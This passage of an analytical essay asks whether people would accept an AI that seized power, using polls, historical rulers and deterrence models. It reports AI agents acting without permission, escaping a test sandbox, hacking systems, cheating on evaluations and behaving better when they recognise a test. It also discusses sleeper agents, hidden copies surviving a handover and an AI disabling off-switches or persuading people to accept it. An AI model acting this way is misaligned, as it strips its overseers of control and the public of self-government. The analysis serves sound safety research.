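| I would most like another person to make them on my behalf | 8.4% |
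| I would most like to decide myself, with an AI helping me understand the issues | 49.7% |
| Even if AI decides more accurately, it should never decide the rules everyone lives under | 65.8% |
| Even if AI decides more accurately, it should never set a criminal sentence | 70.6% |

If respondents to the first two questions were similar, at least nine in ten of those who thought AI would decide better than politicians still did not want it to decide for them. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decisions because humans are the ones affected. That reason would apply however good the AI's decisions were. But few participants wanted another person to decide for them either, so some of the apparent opposition to AI is a dislike of being left out of decisions.

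These participants were all internet users and two thirds were under 35, so the percentages do not describe the world's population. Sources also differ on the share who think AI could decide better. Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37 per cent, and Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives nearly 38 per cent for the fourth round. The project's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58 per cent and does not explain the difference.

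In the same review, 28 per cent said that an AI should set aside existing rules or authorities when its calculations point to a better result, which is the closest any answer comes to approving of a seizure. They were a minority, and it is easy to agree with an abstract statement that assumes a better outcome. Still, an AI that seized power might not face universal opposition at first.

The early supporters of an AI that seized power might be fairly privileged. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a 2020 global survey in which 47 per cent of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI making decisions, compared with 35 per cent of manufacturing and service workers.

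### Fear of AI and the dispute over handing over decisions

Most Americans would start out afraid of an AI ruler. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC. About eight in ten, including large majorities in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Kemal, by contrast, was already a war hero when he abolished the sultanate.

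Some of this fear is about the people who make or use AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI acting on its own. Agnew reports that 57 per cent of Global Dialogues participants trusted AI chatbots but only 35 per cent trusted AI companies. An AI that seized power could therefore claim to be protecting the public from its makers. Josephus similarly thought ordinary Romans supported the emperors because they saw them as a curb on the senators' greed.

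In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should voluntarily hand decisions over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI objected that people should keep control of the future.

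Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

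The comparison with cars is limited because a passenger chooses the destination and can get out, whereas a government has to choose a direction for people who disagree about where to go. None of these leaders defended an AI taking power without permission. If better results are a reason for people to hand over power, they are also a reason to ask those people for it first.

Some people in the AI industry expect AI to end up in charge without wanting it to. According to The Harvard Crimson (2026), Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that people share this "silent consensus" because they think AI control is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If the public came to share this expectation, an AI that seized power might meet little resistance, but people would be resigned to its rule rather than convinced that it had a right to rule.

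### Why good results might still win people over

People may not know how they would feel about an AI government until they had lived under a good one. Hungry Romans demanded more power for Augustus, although most of them detested the idea of a king. An AI might provide far more than grain. If it cured most cancers, made the average family several times richer and nearly eliminated violent crime, almost every household would include somebody who owed it their life or their comfort. Many people would probably feel grateful, even if they had once told pollsters they opposed AI rule.

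People also accept many useful authorities they did not elect. Central banks set interest rates and drug regulators decide which medicines are safe, yet few people can name anyone who runs either. This is the best everyday evidence that good results can make up for the lack of an election. But these institutions get their powers from laws that a parliament can repeal, which may be part of why people accept them.

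An AI could also be good at making unwelcome decisions easier to accept. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue and a display shows them beside predicted levels of support. In a randomized experiment, 181 people encountered decisions that went against their preferences, and those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. A ruler could use such a tool fairly, to help people understand one another, or unfairly, by choosing whose experiences to show.

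South Korea's history suggests that even enormous economic gains might not win acceptance for a government that seized power. Park's party lost the popular vote in 1978 despite years of rapid growth, and similar growth did little for the reputation of Chun, whose soldiers had killed civilians in Gwangju. How an AI took power could therefore matter as much as what it did afterwards. If it had killed people or cut off a city's electricity to force a surrender, curing diseases later might not make up for it.

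*Should OneQuadrillionOwls be worried?*, a 2025 Marginal Revolution post, quotes an internet commenter who imagines an AI gaining power by being effective and winning trust. A group that fears its growing control then turns against it, and chaos follows. The commenter thinks governing well would not be enough, because some people would object to what the AI is. The scenario is speculation, but it fits the Global Dialogues answers about who should make the rules.

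Unbroken success would also make acceptance harder to detect. If an AI never caused a recession or lost a war, nobody would find out whether its support could outlast bad results. Gratitude might fade as well, since people who have always had clean water are seldom grateful for it.

### Who would measure the results

People can judge a government by its results only if they know what those results are. An AI that controlled the statistics office and the news could report false ones. People would still notice if the shops were empty or the local hospital closed, just as Soviet citizens knew about queues without honest statistics. But individuals would find it much harder to check claims about gradual improvements across a whole country.

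Suppose an AI government announces that life expectancy has risen from 80 to 95. In a population of stable size, about one person in 80 would have died each year before the change and one in 95 afterwards. Someone who knows 150 people of typical ages would expect about 19 of them to die over ten years at the old rate and about 16 at the new one. The number of deaths in a group that small often varies by four or more by chance. Without independent statistics, a person would therefore find even a 15-year gain in life expectancy very hard to notice, and a false claim of one just as hard to expose. Even an honest AI could not prove its success to anyone who doubted its figures.

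People also need something to compare the results with. An AI could say that it had prevented a war or a pandemic, but nobody could observe what would have happened without it. Voters today can look at neighbouring countries or remember the previous government. If one AI governed everywhere, there would be no neighbouring countries to look at, and memories of human government would become less useful as the world changed.

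Support might also come from dependence. Romans relied on Augustus for grain, but an AI that ran farms, power stations and hospitals would have far more control over people's survival. Experiments have had mixed results on whether depending on an authority makes people think better of it. If it does, an AI's approval ratings could rise without it treating people any better than the government it replaced.

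Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. For example, Japan's government cut its land tax in 1877 because angry farmers could cause it trouble. A government with automated workers and weapons would not have that reason to respond, so whether it governed well would depend almost entirely on its own goals.

If an AI ruler needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers, it would be harder to tell from people's behaviour whether they accepted its rule. Historians treat tax payments and voluntary military service as signs of acceptance, and those signs would disappear.

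### How well AI can persuade people

An AI ruler could also try to persuade people to accept it. In the largest experiments on AI political persuasion, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive version moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month after people talked to one widely used model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

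Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it to use particular strategies made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them many factual claims, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. About 30 per cent of the most persuasive version's claims were inaccurate.

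Views of candidates can be harder to change than views of policies. In separate experiments from 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for a candidate shortly before real elections. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters about 10 points.

These results could understate or overstate what an AI ruler could do. The experiments mostly tested a single conversation with models that are now more than a year old, and the participants remained free to hear the other side. An AI in power could talk to everyone daily and silence its critics. On the other hand, the participants had agreed to talk, and few had any reason to think the model was defending its own hold on power. People who knew their government had seized power might discount what its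 chatbots told them, as many people under communist governments discounted the newspapers.

AI can also inform people or strengthen the views they already have. The Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 review cites a study, conducted jointly with the UK AI Security Institute, that found talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. In the project's surveys, 47 per cent of participants said chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs. An AI ruler that wanted to keep people quiet would have to stop its opponents from gaining the same certainty.

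Persuasion therefore makes people more likely to say they accept an AI government, but it also makes their answers less informative. An anonymous poll would not reveal this problem, because people who had been persuaded would answer sincerely. Under Williams's critical theory principle, acceptance does not justify a ruler's power if that power produced it, so much of this support would not count as a justification.

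### A ruler who does not die

Over generations, the people who remembered electing their governments would still die out, and children would grow up thinking of AI rule as normal. Those children might also respect it because it seemed old, as participants in experiments did with capitalism and the caste system.

Growing up with advanced technology does not seem to have made young people more accepting of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) also found that younger American adults were deeply sceptical about AI. But today's young adults grew up under human governments, so their opinions are weak evidence of what children who knew only AI rule would think. Koreans under 35 in 1945 had known only Japanese rule, and most evidently still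 rejected it.

The larger difference is that nobody would succeed the AI. When a human ruler dies, the next one often needs supporters quickly and has to offer them something. William II promised the English better laws in 1088, Henry I issued his charter in 1100, and Henry III's guardians reissued Magna Carta in 1216. In Turkey, Atatürk died in 1938 and his successor allowed opposition parties from 1945. A ruler's death gives people a chance to bargain that they might never get under an AI, though it does not always lead to better terms, as the Romans found in AD 41 and South Koreans in 1979.

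Updating the AI could sometimes give people similar bargaining power, if several versions competed to replace an old one and needed human support to win. An AI that chose and trained its own replacement would have no reason to allow such a contest. Some people might welcome the lack of a succession, because disputes over who should rule next have caused many civil wars, including the one that followed Nero's death.

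Without a succession, people would also find it harder to separate the government from the crime that created it. William's army burned villages in Yorkshire, but by 1200 the king of England was his great-great-grandson, who had taken no part in it. South Koreans can condemn Park's coup and accept the republic, and Chun's political heirs could disown him. An AI that had seized power would still be in office a century later. A family whose ancestors it had killed would be dealing with the killer itself, and any apology from the government would be an admission of the AI's own guilt.

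An AI with no successors could not gain a title retrospectively in the way Hume described, but it could eventually claim to have held power longer than any human dynasty.

### Longer lives and faster change

If an AI government helped people live much longer, it would slow generational replacement. To estimate how much, suppose the population stays the same size, everyone becomes an adult at 20, and everyone dies at the same age, *L*. The share of adults who were already adults when the AI seized power *t* years earlier is then (*L* − 20 − *t*)/(*L* − 20), until it reaches zero.

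| Age at death | Share after 44 years | Years until the share falls to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 27% | 56 |
| 120 | 56% | 93 |
| 150 | 66% | 121 |

In Rome, where many people died young, the comparable share after 44 years was about 7 per cent. If nobody died and the number of adults grew by 1 per cent a year, the share would take nearly 270 years to fall that far. So the better an AI was at keeping people alive, the longer it would have to govern people who remembered choosing their own rulers.

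Those memories would not necessarily make people hostile to the AI. Older South Koreans, who grew up under Park, are his strongest supporters. People might remember the governments before the AI mainly for corruption and war, especially if the AI's schools and news kept emphasizing both. If people lived longer, first-hand knowledge of the old order would last longer too, but they would still disagree about whether that order had been good.

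Very rapid change could have the opposite effect. If AI transformed work, medicine and schooling within ten years, the institutions it had replaced might soon seem as remote as the shogunate did to Japanese people in 1900. The skills needed to restore human government could also disappear before the memories of it did. A judge or an electrical engineer aged 40 when the AI took over would reach retirement age in about 25 years, and there might be nobody to train a replacement. People could then stop trying to restore human government because they no longer knew how to run it, even if they still thought the AI had no right to rule.

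Fast change can also make people angrier. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. In the 1870s, Japan's government introduced conscription, new schools and a new land tax within a few years, and villagers rioted. An AI that improved people's lives quickly might win support for the improvements but still face resistance from those who felt nobody had asked them.

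How long hope of a restoration lasts may depend more on surviving institutions than on memory. The senators who tried to bring back the Roman Republic in AD 41 had never lived under it. But they still had a Senate to meet in and consuls to convene it, because Augustus had kept the old institutions while taking away most of their power.

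## Whether elite bargains and constitutional limits could form under an AI that seized power

Some human rulers won over former opponents within a few years by giving them offices or accepting legal limits. They usually made these concessions because they needed help from people who could refuse it. An AI that did not need people's help would lack that reason to make concessions.

### What human rulers needed

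Everything a ruler needed from other people gave somebody the power to refuse, and rulers often paid to prevent a refusal.

| What the ruler needed | What others got in return | What an AI might use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | About five years' pay for each Roman guardsman who backed Claudius | Autonomous weapons and robots |
| Officials | Nearly 80 per cent of Japan's public posts for former samurai | Copies of itself |
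| Taxpayers | A lower land tax for Japanese landowners | Automated farms and factories |
| An accepted heir | Magna Carta, reissued by Henry III's guardians | Nothing, since it need not die |

People can also limit a ruler without rebelling or negotiating. In December 2024, some South Korean soldiers limited President Yoon by carrying out his orders half-heartedly.

Even dictators now depend on many soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. It considers future AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. If such systems obeyed one person, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. The new ruler could then replace even the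 people who had supported the coup. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. A ruler would have little reason to pay a person more than that for work a robot did equally well.

Davidson and his colleagues write mainly about human plotters, such as heads of state, generals and the executives of AI companies. They only briefly mention an AI seizing power for itself, which could happen if plotters used AI systems whose real aims they had misjudged and those systems later overthrew them. But the point about replacing people also applies to an AI, because robots that could fight for a general could also fight for an AI. Some of the proposed safeguards apply less well. For example, training AI systems to refuse a plotter's orders would not stop an AI acting on its own aims.

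The report relies on reasoning and invented scenarios, since nobody has staged such a coup. Its closest real parallel is the "resource curse", in which governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxes tend to become less accountable. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. A ruler who does not need taxpayers may therefore leave strong existing limits in place but has little reason to agree to new ones, and the limits on an AI that had seized power would have to be new.

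### Promises to people the AI would soon not need

An AI might still need human allies at first, and could try to win them over by promising money or high office. But it might not keep those promises once it no longer needed the allies.

Suppose an AI needs an engineer to run power stations for five years, until robots can take over, and promises her $200,000 a year for 40 years. After five years it has paid her $1 million and no longer needs her, but it still owes her $7 million. If it cares only about what it gets in return, it will stop paying. She could ask for the money in advance, but that would protect her only if the AI could not take it back. Japan's government also stopped paying its samurai once it no longer needed them as soldiers, but it gave them bonds and hired many of them, partly because they could revolt.

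However, keeping such promises might cost an AI very little. If it made the economy a hundred times larger, it could pay everyone their present income with 1 per cent of output. Generals and judges could then live comfortably, which would give them a reason to stay quiet, but they would have no way to demand better terms or stop the AI from breaking its promises.

An AI might also want well-liked people to vouch for it. Augustus benefited from having respected nobles as consuls, and an AI might keep a parliament or a royal family for the same reason. If it really wanted people to accept its rule, they could bargain by withholding their acceptance. But they would lose this bargaining power if the AI could persuade them to accept it anyway, or if it cared only about looking popular.

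Co-opting elites could probably help an AI through its early years in power. It is less likely to lead to lasting limits on the AI's rule, because elites would lose bargaining power as the AI built replacements for them.

### When a ruler keeps a limit

A simple model shows why the power to punish matters. A ruler who cares only about gains and losses will keep a limit if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that others punish a breach, *L* is what the ruler loses if they do, and *G* is what the ruler gains from the breach.

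Suppose a king could gain 1,000 points by unlawfully seizing a baron's land. The other barons have a 90 per cent chance of finding out, a 50 per cent chance of joining forces if they do, and a 45 per cent chance of winning if they fight. Multiplying these gives about a 20 per cent chance of punishment. If defeat would lose the king 10,000 points, his expected loss is about 2,000, which is more than he would gain, so he does better to leave the land alone. An AI that nobody can punish has an expected loss of zero, however severe the penalty.

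| Invented figures | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | Average cost of breach | Gain from breach | Keeps the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King facing armed barons | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Same king with a hired foreign army | 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | No |
| AI that nobody can punish | 0% | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | No |
| AI at slight risk, with little to gain | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
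| AI at some risk, with a long future to lose | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes |

The last row is the most hopeful. An AI that expected to rule for thousands of years would have much more to lose than a 50-year-old king, so even a small chance of removal might restrain it. But it would also have more to gain by making itself safe from removal. Suppose that disabling people's off-switch would let it commit 200 later breaches worth 1,000 points each, or 200,000 points in total. Only a chance of punishment above 20 per cent would then deter the attempt. A check strong enough to prevent ordinary abuses could therefore be much too weak to stop the AI from disabling it.

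The model leaves out conscience, habit and miscalculation. Some kings kept promises they could have broken, and King John broke his despite the barons' armies. A ruler who dislikes breaking promises suffers an extra loss, *C*, from each breach, and keeps the limit if *pL* + *C* is greater than *G*. If nobody could punish an AI ruler, *pL* would be zero, and the AI would keep the limit only if *C* were greater than *G*.

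### Dependence on people, hardware and rival AIs

An AI that seized power now would depend on thousands of people, who might be able to bargain with it, so the assumption that nobody could punish an AI is much too strong for today's systems. These systems run on chips in large data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced chips.

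Workers' bargaining power would depend on how quickly their refusal to work hurt the AI. Suppose chip makers stopped work and a tenth of the AI's remaining chips failed each year. After six years it would still have more than half of them, which might be long enough to build its own factories. Electricians could stop a data centre in minutes, but they would have to agree to act together, and cutting the power to a whole region would also harm its hospitals and homes. Workers' bargaining power would be greatest just after the seizure, so they would need to use it then to win limits that outlasted it.

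Rival AIs might act like the barons in the model. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that no single developer's systems could carry out a coup. But having many AI systems does not guarantee rivalry. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to work out how to cheat on an evaluation. The incident shows that many agents can work together on something their developer did not authorize, but these agents all came from one company, so it does not show that rival companies' systems would conspire.

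Even AIs that were real rivals might bargain only for themselves. Magna Carta did far more for barons than for unfree peasants. Several AIs could agree on rules for dividing electricity and territory that gave people no say. They would have more reason to include people if a contest between them was close enough for human support to decide it.

### An AI that values consent

An AI might refuse to abuse its power simply because it cares whether people agree to its rule. This would solve the problem of punishment, since *C* could be very large. Companies already try to train AI systems to respect human oversight.

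The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a testing environment and hacked several companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The company blames its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

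In those three incidents, Anthropic had deliberately turned off some safeguards to test the models' hacking abilities, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. None of the models was trying to govern anyone. Still, they acted without other people's permission in order to complete a test, and that behavior is a poor basis for assuming that a more powerful system would respect a population's refusal to be governed.

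A seizure of power would itself be evidence against the hope that the AI valued consent. Suppose that 90 of 100 possible AI systems value consent, that 1 per cent of those 90 would take power anyway, perhaps to stop a disaster, and that half of the other 10 would. The expected number of seizures is then 0.9 by systems that value consent and 5 by systems that do not, so the chance that an AI that seized power valued consent would be 0.9 in 5.9, or about 15 per cent. The figures are invented, but a seizure would lower the chance under any assumptions in which valuing consent makes a seizure less likely.

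### Reading an AI's aims

Barons could only guess what a king intended, but researchers can examine the numbers inside an AI model while it works. If researchers could reliably read the AI's aims this way, people might have good reason to trust it even if they couldn't punish it.

Some of these methods look promising. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving words and producing them, into readable text. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting AI, found a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and built detectors that can pick it up in real time. These detectors are useful for spotting a known kind of misconduct, but establishing everything a model might do once it had power is much harder.

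Inspecting a model's internals can also correct a misleading test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 per cent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. It had become better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being in a test, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. In this case, the researchers knew to look for test awareness. The true rate could have been higher, because they suppressed that awareness only partly.

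The researchers who build these tools do not think they are ready to be relied on this heavily. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text now support some of the company's monitoring, but he says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals.

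Developers monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this easier way of checking on AI is becoming less dependable. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

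Better tools could reverse this trend, and they would be most useful before an AI gained power. Afterwards, the AI might control the computers that ran the inspection, or refuse to let anyone examine its newest version. In the model, inspection makes people more likely to discover a planned breach, but no more likely to win the fight that follows.

### An AI that gives power back

The best outcome after a seizure would be for the AI to restore human control and let people remove it. Some human rulers have given up great power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator during a military crisis in 458 BC. According to the traditional story, he won within sixteen days and resigned at once. But the Romans had appointed him lawfully for six months at most, and the people around him expected him to step down.

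AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Rost suggests that a very capable AI might choose to be corrigible because it concluded that human trust was necessary for good government. He leaves open whether this differs from training it to have the right values. An AI that had seized power could possibly make that choice, but no AI has yet been in a position to give up a government, and the incidents of 2026 give little reason to count on it.

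People would also need to be able to tell whether the AI had given up control. It might return the ministries and the army but keep hidden copies of itself, or leave behind software that would obey it later. Forethought warns that AI systems could pass secret loyalties on to the next generation of systems they help build, and notes that researchers have already made simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. A convincing handover would therefore require equipment that the AI had not designed and people who knew how to run it. After such a handover, people would be accepting their own government rather than the AI's.

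### Rost's framework for superintelligent authority

Rost starts from a more favourable case than a seizure. He imagines people giving a superintelligent AI a limited job, such as checking compliance with treaties. A constitution restricts its powers, human institutions can override or dissolve its role, and its mandate needs regular renewal. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. He asks whether this arrangement could meet six conditions drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

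| Condition | What it requires | What Rost finds |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its authority | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It explains its actions and faces sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | It cannot interfere with people as it pleases | Structural failure that needs new theory |
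| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels cannot | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Government can carry on if it fails | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if any version of the arrangement would face it because the AI is so much more capable than its overseers. Legitimacy fails if nobody can follow the AI's reasons even with full access to its workings. If better tools could translate those reasons, this would become a technical problem rather than a structural one. Non-domination fails because the AI could interfere with people at will, even if it never did. Subsidiarity fails because legislatures would keep giving a successful AI more work, a crisis would push it beyond its mandate, and complex problems would make the limits of its job unclear. Resilience fails because everything would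 depend on one system, though several AIs with different aims might reduce that risk.

His most useful point is that checks on a far superior AI could all fail together, because they would all depend on the same human ability to understand what it was doing. By contrast, if a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint another. Suppose each of three checks has an 8 per cent chance of leading to punishment. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92³, or 22 per cent, which would be enough to deter the king in the earlier example. If they succeed or fail together, the chance is still 8 per cent, which is too low to deter him.

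An AI that had seized power would be a harder case, because it would start without a mandate, legal boundaries or an agreed means of removal. But Rost's analysis is conceptual and includes no tests of a real system. It is also more about rightful authority than acceptance, and people might accept an AI that met none of the six conditions.

Rost considers the objection that his framework guarantees a negative result because it applies standards from democratic theory to something that people by definition cannot understand. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same conditions, and that central banks largely meet the standard for accountability. This shows that some experts can satisfy the framework, but not that a far superior ruler could. People can also enforce some limits without understanding a ruler's reasoning. For example, if a court orders an AI to return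 a family's house, anyone can see whether the family has moved back in.

### How to tell whether the limits are real

Constitutionalization under an AI would therefore be easiest to recognize from visible events. The first would be a court ruling against the AI on something it valued, such as its supply of electricity. The AI would have to comply and leave the judges in office. Obeying a hundred rulings about pensions would be weak evidence, because an AI that planned to escape its limits later could lose all of those cases without endangering its plan. The judges would also have to be people the AI had not chosen, unlike in Gabon, where the coup leader had chosen all nine members of the court that confirmed his election.

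People would also need to control enough military power to enforce a ruling. Japan's 1889 constitution constrained ministers, but officers could still start a war without the cabinet's permission. Forethought suggests requiring several officials to approve large military operations, letting courts veto unlawful orders, and giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that does not depend on an AI's judgement. Officials could test such switches with surprise drills, shutting down some of the AI's weapons and data centres and checking that they stayed off. An AI might tolerate a small drill that left it plenty of other weapons and data centres, so the drills would have to include systems it could not easily do without.

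Independent information is easier to check. Towns could keep their own paper registers of births and deaths, and auditors could compare them with the AI's published figures. Journalists would need presses and communications that the AI did not run, and would need to be able to publish damaging stories without losing their jobs or their freedom. An elected assembly could also refuse the AI more computing power, much as Japan's first Diet forced ministers to accept a smaller budget, and outside inspectors could count the AI's chips to check that it complied.

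The hardest test of constitutional limits on the AI would be using a procedure to remove it. Pinochet left the presidency after losing a vote, and Turkey's founding party handed over power in 1950. Suspending an AI for a month would be weaker evidence, because it might cooperate only because it expected to come back. People would have to remove it with no promise of return, govern without it for years, and find that no hidden copy interfered. The first attempt would be dangerous, because they could not be sure the procedure would work.
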